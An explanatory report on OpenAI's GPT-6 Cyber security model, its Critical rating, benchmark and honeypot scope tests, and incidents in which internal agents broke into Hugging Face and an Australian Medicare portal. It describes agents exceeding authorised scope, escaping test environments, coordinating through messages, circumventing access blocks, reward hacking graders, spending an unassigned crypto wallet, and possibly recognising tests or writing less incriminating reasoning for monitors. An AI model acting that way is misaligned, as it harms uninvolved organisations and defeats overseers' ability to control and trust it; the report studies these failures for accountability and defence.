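Irregular, an outside security laboratory, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the laboratory's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Some of the solved challenges involved zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group.

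This finding weakens the case for the Critical rating, because the first route to Critical requires exploits for "many" hardened critical systems. The expert assessments covered only two systems, and Irregular found that the best-protected targets withstood Astra's attacks. Irregular may have given Astra less time or fewer subagents, but the system card doesn't include those details. OpenAI treats all such tests as a lower limit on what a model can do, since better tools or longer attempts might reveal more. On that view, two unaided successes against widely used products justify the stricter rating, even if they don't prove that Astra could repeat them across many systems.

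### What the rating implied for GPT-6 Cyber

Axios had contrasted GPT-5.6-Cyber with Astra in August, noting that the cyber model had reached only High. Sol, the model GPT-5.6-Cyber was built on, was the more useful comparison for predicting GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.6-Cyber separately before release and found that the extra training had improved some specialised skills, but not enough to raise the model from Sol's High rating to Critical.

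A cyber model based on Astra would start at Critical. Training it further to find zero-days and build exploits was very unlikely to make it less dangerous, so a reader in September could have correctly predicted its rating with some confidence.

The rating also made the lower refusal rate harder to justify. OpenAI had said that a model like Astra could cause severe harm if a malicious person used it or if it acted without permission. Astra's refusals were part of the protection against malicious use. In a test with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%. A cyber model refuses less by design, so OpenAI has to rely more on checking who its customers are and monitoring what they do.

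A model could act without permission even if every customer is honest. In its August announcement, OpenAI said it was "prioritizing alignment training and testing for upcoming Daybreak releases". Alignment here means that a model does what its developers and users intend, including staying within the authorised scope. The announcement also shows that OpenAI planned more Daybreak releases.

OpenAI had written that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved in the break-in at Hugging Face, "nor are any other models planned for an upcoming release". The grammar is poor, but the context makes it clear that none of the models OpenAI planned to release were involved either. The Next Web instead reported that OpenAI had no other models planned for an upcoming release.

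The restricted launch was predictable too, since OpenAI had written in April that models with fewer refusals need "more restrictive deployments".

### What stayed unknown

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), dated 3 September, also contained a clue to Forlini's unnamed product. It mentioned that the company had just published its approach to building a "Defense Factory", in which agents continuously look for vulnerabilities and prepare tested fixes for people to review. This was then a design for other organisations to adapt, but it resembled the product Forlini described, and one of the two products OpenAI presented in November has the same name.

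Nobody outside the testing could have known how well GPT-6 Cyber would perform. Astra had already scored 100% on ExploitBench, so a newer model could not improve on that result. Earlier ExploitGym scores could not be used to predict its score either, because OpenAI had changed how it ran the test. GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored 39.5% in June, but by November the newer GPT-5.6-Cyber had only 32.1%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI had found the newer model better when it compared the two in August, so the change in the test almost certainly caused the drop.

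The price of GPT-6 Cyber was also unknown. In September, OpenAI offered verified government bodies Daybreak Blue at half price and said they could request Daybreak Red at "standard commercial pricing", but this did not indicate what an unannounced model would cost. C5N's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6 Cyber, una inteligencia artificial capaz de hallar fallas críticas* later gave its price as $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens.

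OpenAI had given no release date. Astra's Critical rating made the earlier gaps a less reliable guide, because all three previous cyber models came out before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and a cyber model with fewer refusals might need longer.

It was also unclear which safeguards would apply. Daybreak already required identity checks and legal undertakings. From 1 September, it also required individual accounts to use hardware security keys, small devices that confirm who is logging in. Astra had a newer safeguard, a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that appears unauthorised. During a penetration test, the monitor would need information about what the customer had permitted, or it would interrupt much legitimate work. Help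 Net Security reported that OpenAI later added monitoring for actions outside the user's authorisation.

OpenAI had warned in April that it might limit access to its more permissive models for customers whose agreements prevent it from keeping their data. In September, a hospital or bank with such an agreement could not tell whether it would have to give up the agreement to use GPT-6 Cyber.

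## Incident reports: agents that entered systems without permission

As background to her September report, Forlini cited two cases in which "rogue" OpenAI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In June an agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and in July a group of agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI was running all of these agents in internal tests and had not asked any of them to attack those systems.

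### The Hugging Face breach

The agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in which OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym in an environment without direct internet access. OpenAI had turned off its filters and reduced the models' refusals to measure the most they could do. An agent passes a task by exploiting a program and retrieving a hidden piece of text. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and some tasks may have no solution.

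Agents that were stuck exploited vulnerabilities in OpenAI's research systems, reached the internet and left messages where other agents could read them. Ninety-three percent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved tasks. The agents also searched outside services for answers. On 9 July one agent took control of part of an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, but found nothing useful there. By 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, apparently because ExploitGym solutions might be stored there.

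The break-in did not improve the scores the agents got by cheating. Most of them already had the hidden text, but some had read the test's published code, in which the grader also checks which vulnerability an agent used. OpenAI's version of the grader did not make that check.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts its security alerts helped detect the intrusion. Staff then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, closed the routes the agents had used and reported it to law enforcement. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible.

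OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents got in. OpenAI staff linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company announced its involvement the next day. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the hack from Hugging Face, weeks later. The dates count against this, since OpenAI announced its involvement only ten days after the break-in. Hugging Face's public notice may still have helped OpenAI's investigators, who made the connection four days after it appeared.

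OpenAI could have stopped the agents much sooner. One of its teams saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests, but the people in charge of responding to the outage did not know how significant the messages were.

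Accounts of the agents' access grew more serious over time. Hugging Face first reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with its public models. Dubach (2026) lists five customer datasets, one database and some code repositories. According to OpenAI's narrative, the agents ran code on dozens of servers and took full control of one, while the timeline on the same page lists administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

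An unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, carried out most of the activity. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one exploit and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI said that neither GPT-5.6-Cyber nor any model then planned for release took part. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because GPT-5.6-Cyber is built on Sol.

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and accepted that it should never have happened. It blamed the models' training and its own failure to apply its usual safeguards to internal tests. It estimated that a program monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But it based this estimate on the monitoring it had in late August, after studying the incident, and the July version might have done worse. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)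 quoted Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who objected to blaming the technology at all: "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards".

### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI had asked the agent in Australia to research public spending on medicines, as part of an internal evaluation unrelated to security testing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, puts the break-in at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, which researchers use for aggregate figures. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the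 restriction.

OpenAI said publicly that the information its agent accessed "included aggregate health statistics and internal file names", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The company had told Services Australia, which runs the portal, in an email that the agent had also read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

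Nobody in Australia noticed the break-in. OpenAI found it while reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", a review it began after the Hugging Face breach. It had documented the break-in by 12 August but didn't write to Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it the following afternoon. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard of it on 19 September.

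| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| Owner found out | Within days, from its own monitoring | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI found out | 19–20 July | By 12 August |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", and he complained to its chief executive, Sam Altman. He also wanted to know why the government's systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, called the incident "utterly unacceptable" but its impact "relatively minor". Both can be true, because the agent had no right to the data but the data was not sensitive.

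OpenAI attributed the delay after the break-in was discovered to "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. By 29 September it had apologised and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised again before a parliamentary committee on 6 October. He conceded that OpenAI should have gone straight to government officials, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. He said staff had treated the break-in as a technical matter and had looked for technical people to tell.

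It is unclear which model was involved. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) calls it a research model, and Information Age describes an internal agent without the usual safeguards. OpenAI's assurance about GPT-5.6-Cyber concerned only Hugging Face, so it does not settle whether a cyber model was involved in Australia, though nothing suggests one was.

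### When the customer is honest

Suppose the dental clinics' software company hires a tester and permits attacks only on the booking website. The tester's agent makes no progress there, but it finds a password for the company that hosts the site, uses it to log in and brings back the patient list. The tester asked for nothing improper, but her agent has broken into a business that never agreed to a test.

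This differs from misuse, in which a customer, or someone with a stolen login, directs the model to attack a system they have no right to attack, and the model does what they want. The tester's agent pursued an assigned goal beyond its authorised scope, which is a form of misalignment. Identity checks and legal undertakings guard against misuse, but they would not have helped in June or July, when OpenAI itself was the user.

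Training may explain part of the behaviour. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for completed tasks, and an automated grader often decides whether a task is complete. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), said that when the grader misses a cheat, "it pays out anyway, and such cheats become more likely next time". OpenAI's investigation supports this explanation. The company found that agents in a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1 increasingly probed for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and that training then reinforced the habit.

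Telling an agent its limits may not keep it within them. At Hugging Face, one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" but carried on. Another held back until a different agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, which it treated as authorisation. Some agents declined to join in. In a separate case that Forlini reported, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family spent cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned".

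The problem is harder for a security model than for most. An agent researching medicine prices can stop when a website refuses it access, but a penetration tester's agent is meant to get past such refusals, and only the authorised scope determines which barriers it may attack. OpenAI says that Astra, the basis of GPT-6 Cyber, respects its authorised scope better than Sol does. The incidents don't show whether this is also true of GPT-6 Cyber, because its further training could have improved or worsened this behaviour.

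### Why 19 incidents do not give a rate

The Hugging Face breach is a single case, but it is well documented and enough to prove that agents can leave a test environment and enter a company's live systems without anyone directing them to. People also saw the warnings and let the agents continue, which a test of the model alone would not have revealed.

By 16 October OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. Dividing 19 by the billions of runs in its review would give a tiny but meaningless rate, because most of those runs may have offered no opportunity to break into anything, and the Hugging Face incident alone involved many agents and thousands of actions. OpenAI also chooses which incidents to publish. It set out its criteria on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment”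 incidents after Hugging Face breach* noted the company's warning that the six reports were not a comprehensive account, and Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, reported that they did not reflect how often misalignment occurs.

Outsiders have found cases that OpenAI had not disclosed. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective had identified more websites where agents, seemingly OpenAI's, had acted without permission. Global News cited a Reuters report that OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and decided not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident. The company did disclose other cases itself, announcing in August that two outside testing firms had also seen its models go beyond the intended boundaries of a test (OpenAI, 2026).

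METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a wider list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It has 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. In 25 of the cases, the agent also used some deception. The list helps to compare the severity of known cases, but it can't be used to calculate a rate either, because METR adds incidents as it finds them.

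Fewer incident reports wouldn't necessarily mean that newer models were behaving better. Investigators relied heavily on the models' written reasoning to work out what had happened, and OpenAI has found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning.

### Caution or access?

Axios pointed out that OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August while it was still investigating the Hugging Face breach, and days after it delayed Astra over that model's hacking abilities. Fortune's report on GPT-6 Cyber appeared on the day Australia announced the Medicare breach. Given this timing, a sceptic could reasonably ask why a company that took almost two months to discover one of its own break-ins should give customers a stronger model that refuses fewer requests. Business Today drew a milder lesson from the coincidence, that AI security now also depends on controlling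 what agents do when they meet a restriction.

OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. In July, it used the breach to argue for giving such models to defenders, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. It also expects other developers' models, including ones that anybody can download, to reach similar abilities soon. If they do, withholding GPT-6 Cyber would deprive defenders of it without stopping attackers for long. OpenAI can also point out that the July agents ran without the protections its customers' models have, and that it strengthened some of those protections afterwards.

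Hugging Face's experience gives this argument some support. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' filters blocked them because the logs were full of real attack commands. This first-hand account confirms what Goller had said as an outsider. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, which users can download and run on their own machines. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's cooperation and called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

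But his staff needed help reading attack logs, not writing exploits. Daybreak Blue is meant for that work, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its access programme after the breach. The episode is therefore a much better argument for Blue than for GPT-6 Cyber, which belongs to Red. Hugging Face also advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure, partly to keep stolen credentials and attack data from leaving it. GPT-6 Cyber can't meet that need because customers have to send their data to OpenAI to use it.

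## Controlled tests of skill and of staying within scope

Along with GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI published scores from its own tests of how well the model attacks software and how reliably it leaves systems alone when it has no permission to attack them. Outside organisations have examined the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, in much more detail than GPT-6 Cyber.

### Three tests of skill

| Test | What the model gets | What counts as success | GPT-6 Cyber | GPT-6 Astra |
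|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | A specified vulnerability in a remote target | Capturing a hidden text with a working exploit | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Web penetration testing | A web application without its source code | Finding the application's vulnerabilities | 40.3% | 32.0% |
| RemoteExploitBench | Business software such as GitLab and PostgreSQL | Completing the assigned attack | 95% | 0% (refused every task) |

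The tasks in ExploitGym come from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, Chrome's V8 engine and the Linux kernel. Each task specifies the flaw, so the model only has to write a working exploit. The Substack author kenhuangus calls the scoring deliberately blunt, because a task counts only if the model captures the hidden text before time runs out. The test does not cover finding the flaw, judging its severity or writing the patch.

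GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% is better than it may look. At the time of the Hugging Face breach, there were 198 of the 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so a model that solved all the others would have scored 78%. The 48.5% is probably an average over repeated attempts or comes from a smaller set of tasks, since no whole number of tasks out of 898 rounds to 48.5%.

ExploitGym scores are comparable only within one publication, as OpenAI's changes to the test had already shown. In the results that kenhuangus reproduces, GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks, or 13%, about half the share that OpenAI reported for it in June. OpenAI may have allowed more time or more attempts. In the company's November comparison, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%.

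The web test is closer to what a customer would pay for. The model has to find an application's flaws from the outside. OpenAI measured recall, the share of existing vulnerabilities that the model found. GPT-6 Cyber missed about three in five, so a report of no flaws would not show that a website is safe.

Recall also doesn't account for false alarms. If an application has ten flaws, a model that reports all ten along with 500 imaginary ones gets a perfect score, but somebody has to check all 510 reports. ETV Bharat describes the benchmark as new, so there are no scores from earlier models to compare with the 40.3%.

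RemoteExploitBench uses software that many companies run on their own servers. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* names three of the targets: PostgreSQL, a database; GitLab, where programmers store and review code; and Jenkins, which automates building and testing programs. According to ETV Bharat, GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, because it could not get its exploit to work remotely.

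A score of 95% with one failure implies a test of only 19 to 22 tasks, if the model tried each one once. A second failure would have lowered the score by about five points. A model with a true success rate of 80% would still get at least 19 out of 20 tasks right about 7% of the time. GPT-6 Cyber is clearly good at these attacks, but the test is too small to show whether it would fail one time in twenty or one time in ten.

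### More skill or fewer refusals?

The gap between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra is widest on RemoteExploitBench, but it is also least informative about skill there. Astra scored zero because it refused every task while running under Daybreak Blue, with its trained refusals in force. The previous general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similarly answered 2.0% of the requests under Blue in the August refusal test.

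Other tests show that Astra could have done at least some of the work. The security lab Irregular saw it find and exploit a zero-day in a widely used database system. With its safeguards off, Astra also took over a simulated company network in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Refusals therefore probably account for most of the 95-point gap.

On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored 16.4 points more than GPT-5.6-Cyber, a 51% improvement. Astra, the newer base model, was already 10.3 points ahead of GPT-5.6-Cyber without specialised cyber training. Almost two thirds of the improvement therefore came with the newer base model, and the specialised training can account for at most the other 6.1 points.

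Refusals may also explain some of the 6.1-point gap. If GPT-6 Cyber were no more skilled than Astra but never refused, Astra would have to refuse only about one task in eight to drop from 48.5% to 42.4%. The same doubt applies to the web test, because OpenAI's general-purpose models sometimes decline requests like penetration tests.

According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI says the new model beats Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". That is direct evidence of greater skill, though "most" implies that Astra still does as well or better on some tasks. The comparison is also slightly skewed, because the tasks Astra agrees to attempt are probably the more innocent-looking ones, and the specialised training may help more, or less, on the rest.

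If a penetration tester needs an exploit for a Jenkins server, GPT-6 Cyber will probably write one and Astra will decline. Whether GPT-6 Cyber is more skilled or just refuses less often matters little to her, but it matters more for judging the danger. If Astra already has most of GPT-6 Cyber's skill, an attacker who gets past Astra's safeguards gains most of what OpenAI is trying to protect by restricting GPT-6 Cyber. Astra is on general sale, so its refusals and filters may matter as much for public safety as the vetting of Daybreak Red customers.

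### What the Critical rating adds

Business Today reports that GPT-6 Cyber's rating was raised from High to Critical, but the High rating was its predecessor's.

None of the three skill tests could justify the rating on its own. The first route to Critical requires a model to find zero-days as well as exploit them, but ExploitGym specifies the flaw in advance. The web test requires the model to find flaws, but recall does not measure how well defended the applications were. The strongest published evidence is still the pre-release expert assessments of Astra and the fact that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to be more skilled than Astra.

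Critical is the framework's highest level, so the rating cannot show whether the cyber model is more dangerous than Astra, or by how much. The company could double a Critical model's ability to attack hardened systems without changing its rating.

### A decoy beside a hard problem

A honeypot is a decoy system that defenders leave open to attract intruders. OpenAI's ExploitGym Honeypot places one within reach of a model working on an ExploitGym task. The model is authorised to attack a target but could also exploit the honeypot, a service outside the authorised scope. It passes if it leaves the honeypot alone.

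The test follows the pattern of the Hugging Face breach, in which agents stuck on ExploitGym tasks searched other people's servers for solutions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, lists the same test and specifies that the ExploitGym problems are difficult. The difficulty matters because an agent that can solve its task honestly has little reason to cheat.

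OpenAI ran the test on GPT-6 Cyber with and without the safety instructions it gives the model in deployment. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports the failures as shares of graded runs.

| Model | Safety instructions | Stayed within scope | Left scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No | 94.49% | 5.51% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No | 99.93% | 0.07% |
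| GPT-6 Cyber | Yes | 100% | 0% |

Without the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left its scope almost 80 times less often than its predecessor. Even if the exact ratio is uncertain, this improvement is much larger than any gain in skill.

The test checks only whether an agent leaves scope by attacking a neighbouring system. An agent could keep to the permitted server and still do something the server's owner had forbidden, such as deleting live records. The boundary can also be less clear in practice. If the dental clinics' booking website shares a server with another firm's mail system, an agent might misjudge which parts it may touch. The score also doesn't show how GPT-6 Cyber would react to another agent's claim that an attack was permitted, which was enough to persuade one of the agents in July.

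### What 0.07% means over many runs

A failure rate of 0.07% is seven breaches in 10,000 runs. For a customer, the chance of at least one breach across all their runs is more useful. If the runs are independent and each has the same probability *p* of a breach, the chance that all *n* runs stay within scope is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For GPT-6 Cyber without safety instructions, the probability *p* that a run leaves its scope is 0.0007. Over 1,000 runs, the chance that at least one does so is about 50% (1 − 0.9993^1,000 ≈ 0.504).

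| Independent runs | Chance of at least one breach at 0.07% | Chance of at least one breach at 5.51% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 43% |
| 100 | 7% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

A consultant who runs ten jobs a year could reasonably accept the risk in the middle column, but OpenAI has to consider the combined risk across all its customers. The Vanguard USA reports that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Only some have access to Daybreak Red, but together they could quickly reach 1,000 runs. At this rate, OpenAI should expect breaches and plan to catch them.

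The 0.07% is uncertain. A single breach gives that figure, after rounding, only if there were between 1,334 and 1,538 graded runs, and more breaches would mean more runs. In the smallest case, one breach in about 1,400 runs, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.002% to 0.4%. At 0.4%, a customer would reach a 50% chance of a breach after 173 runs instead of 990.

The perfect score with safety instructions has the same limitation. If OpenAI made 1,400 runs, finding no breaches would be good evidence that the true rate is below about 0.2%, but it would not rule out the 0.07% rate measured without the instructions. The difference between one breach and none could easily be luck, so it would not show that the instructions help. If OpenAI made tens of thousands of runs, both results are much firmer.

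Real runs are also unlikely to be independent. If a customer writes an ambiguous scope document and gives it to 50 agents, all 50 may misread it in the same way. The July agents left messages for one another, so one agent's breach made others more likely. If breaches cluster like this, many customers would have none and a few would have several.

The rate also depends on how often the model encounters exploitable systems outside its scope. Every run of the Honeypot test puts such a system within the model's reach while it struggles with a hard problem. An agent that reviews a single program on a computer with no network connection has nothing comparable to attack, whereas one that tests a large company's network might come across dozens of systems outside its scope. The rate in actual use could therefore be lower or higher than 0.07%. Customers can reduce it by blocking access to everything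 outside the scope, as OpenAI advises.

### Could the model recognise the test?

A model may leave a service alone because it has worked out that the service is a decoy, a reason it would not have on a customer's network. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". If GPT-6 Cyber often recognised the honeypot, its 99.93% score would overstate how well it behaves when it does not think it is being tested.

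Knowing that they are being tested is not enough to restrain agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face knew they were working on ExploitGym, which is why they searched for its solutions. The concern is that a model might suspect its restraint is being tested. An unprotected service next to a nearly impossible problem might well look suspicious, especially if the model has learned about the July breach from news reports in its training data.

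GPT-5.6-Cyber's result is weak evidence against this. It exploited the decoy in more than one run in twenty, so the trap was not obvious enough to deter it every time. But a more capable model may be better at noticing traps as well as at writing exploits, and the score alone cannot show whether a model behaved better or was just better at detecting the trap.

OpenAI concedes much of this in the system card for Astra. On 9 September it added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The company tells readers to consider the results alongside the remaining failures, its findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring. It does not claim that the model cannot recognise the test.

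The same revision changed a section on what OpenAI calls verbalised metagaming, in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. Investigators can search that reasoning for signs that a model suspects a test, but their count would be a minimum because they would find only the suspicions it writes down. The search is also less reliable for Astra, whose reasoning reveals less than Sol's, and perhaps for the cyber model built on Astra.

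### Had it practised?

The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that OpenAI's training of GPT-6 Cyber included a simulated evaluation that mimicked the summer's break-in. The Honeypot test is modelled on the same incident, so GPT-6 Cyber may have done well partly because it had been trained on something similar.

OpenAI would have been negligent not to train GPT-6 Cyber against a failure that had just harmed another company, and a test of that training has to resemble the failure. Even after such practice, the high score is good evidence that the model would usually stay within scope if the July incident were repeated, but it is weaker evidence about situations the training did not cover.

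OpenAI's September changes to the Astra card address this objection too. The company clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training, and how the honeypot test relates to the training and to the Hugging Face breach. This matters because a model cannot have practised on a test built later. But if the training included something very similar, a new test may still mostly measure how well the model remembers that training. The clarification also concerns Astra, whereas the cyber model had further training.

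OpenAI told reporters that it had worked to reduce GPT-6 Cyber's tendency towards reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing what the task asks. Reward hacking contributed to the July breach. If OpenAI has reduced it, the improvement should carry over to tasks very different from ExploitGym.

A test based on the Medicare incident, in which the agent had no hacking task, would help show whether a model had learned to respect boundaries in general or only to ignore a vulnerable service beside an ExploitGym problem. The first kind of model should stop when a website refuses it access, but the second might repeat that agent's mistake.

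### Irregular's tests of Astra

The most detailed outside evidence about the base model's skill comes from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the laboratory Irregular. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation but used its own tests. The main test, FrontierCyber, gives a model a security goal and a starting point on a real system, such as a phone, a database or a hosted service. Irregular plants no flaws in the system and gives no hints about where to look.

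Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) explains how Irregular can grade such a test. A full success is easy to confirm because the model retrieves a hidden text or puts the system into a specified state. To detect partial success, Irregular leaves markers that a model could see only by getting past a defence, such as an app with a unique name installed on a phone. If a model that is supposed to be confined to the browser mentions that name in its reasoning, it has almost certainly escaped the browser's limits.

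Irregular broke down Astra's 86 successes in 226 challenges, and Sol's 34, by the difficulty it had predicted.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predictions were not very accurate. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Nobody knows in advance how difficult an unsolved real system will be, so Irregular estimates it from factors like how strong the defences are and how many people have already searched the code.

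This makes Astra's failure on the Elite challenges harder to interpret. There were only seven, and a model able to solve one in five such challenges would still fail all seven about a fifth of the time. The result is consistent with Irregular's conclusion that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, but it is a small sample for setting a firm limit.

Astra exploited a flaw in a common browser, but the sandbox, which isolates web content from the rest of the computer, was off. An attacker would need another flaw to take over an ordinary installation. The database exploit was more worrying because it also worked on the latest release available at the time.

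FrontierCyber changes as its targets receive updates and as Irregular adds challenges. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, published in July, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or 10%, compared with 15% in the later report. The comparison between Sol and Astra is fair because Irregular tested both models on the same snapshot of the benchmark. A fair comparison between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra would require running Astra again on the snapshot used for GPT-6 Cyber.

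In Irregular's other tests, Astra was much better than Sol at getting into systems but hardly any better at evasion. In attacks with many stages, where a model has to plan and recover from mistakes, Astra's average success rate was 59% and Sol's 27%. On short evasion exercises, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%.

### The UK AI Security Institute's network

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. The institute had spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

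GPT-6 Astra took over the network in all 11 of its completed runs, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12. Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the median cost of a successful run at $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they still had no passwords. Engadget's description of GPT-6.2 Astra as having broken in on the first try is therefore too generous. The test showed that both models could take over a hardened network from inside, but not that they could break into one. The models also ran without the protections that OpenAI's customers encounter, and the institute noted that a real attacker would have to avoid or outpace the people defending a network. Even so, the institute thinks the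 models can probably do more than its results show.

### What this implies for GPT-6 Cyber

Neither Irregular nor the institute tested GPT-6 Cyber in these evaluations. It probably has most of the skill they found in Astra, because it is the same model with further training in the same field. But GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than its base model on two of OpenAI's four skill tests in August, so specialised training can weaken some skills. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer general-purpose model, may already be better than GPT-6 Cyber at some tasks, but there is no published comparison.

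The evaluations are even less informative about scope, because they measured how successfully a model attacks, not which systems it leaves alone. An earlier test by the same institute, begun on 25 July, is more relevant. OpenAI disclosed in August that models had gone beyond their permitted scope during that test. The prompt identified the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems that were off limits. The institute found 19 breaches, two by Sol and the rest by another laboratory's models.

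The nineteen events show that Sol sometimes exceeded written limits in a test that OpenAI did not design, though the count does not give a failure rate. GPT-6 Cyber's perfect score with safety instructions would be more convincing if the model repeated it in a similar test.

Dragos, an industrial-security firm, ran the closest thing to an outside test of GPT-6 Cyber. It gave a model very little information and let it explore a mock power plant. Rob T. Lee, the firm's chief AI officer, said the model separated the industrial equipment from the ordinary computers and found two zero-days in engineering software for protective relays, the devices that tell circuit breakers when to cut the power. Lee spoke only of "a frontier model", but ETV Bharat identifies it as GPT-6 Cyber.

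The exercise is useful evidence of skill on unfamiliar equipment, but a single exercise can't establish a success rate, and Dragos is also OpenAI's partner. It was part of a wider set of tests of how the safeguards handled increasingly dangerous requests, from mapping a network to operating devices without permission. OpenAI changed the safeguards after the tests, so there was evidently room for improvement.

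## Use on real software

Real software has no answer key, so its maintainers have to judge whether a reported flaw is genuine. OpenAI's two main examples of GPT-6 Cyber's work on real software are the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has publicly praised the results. For Linux, most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, and news reports disagree about what OpenAI counted.

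### Firefox

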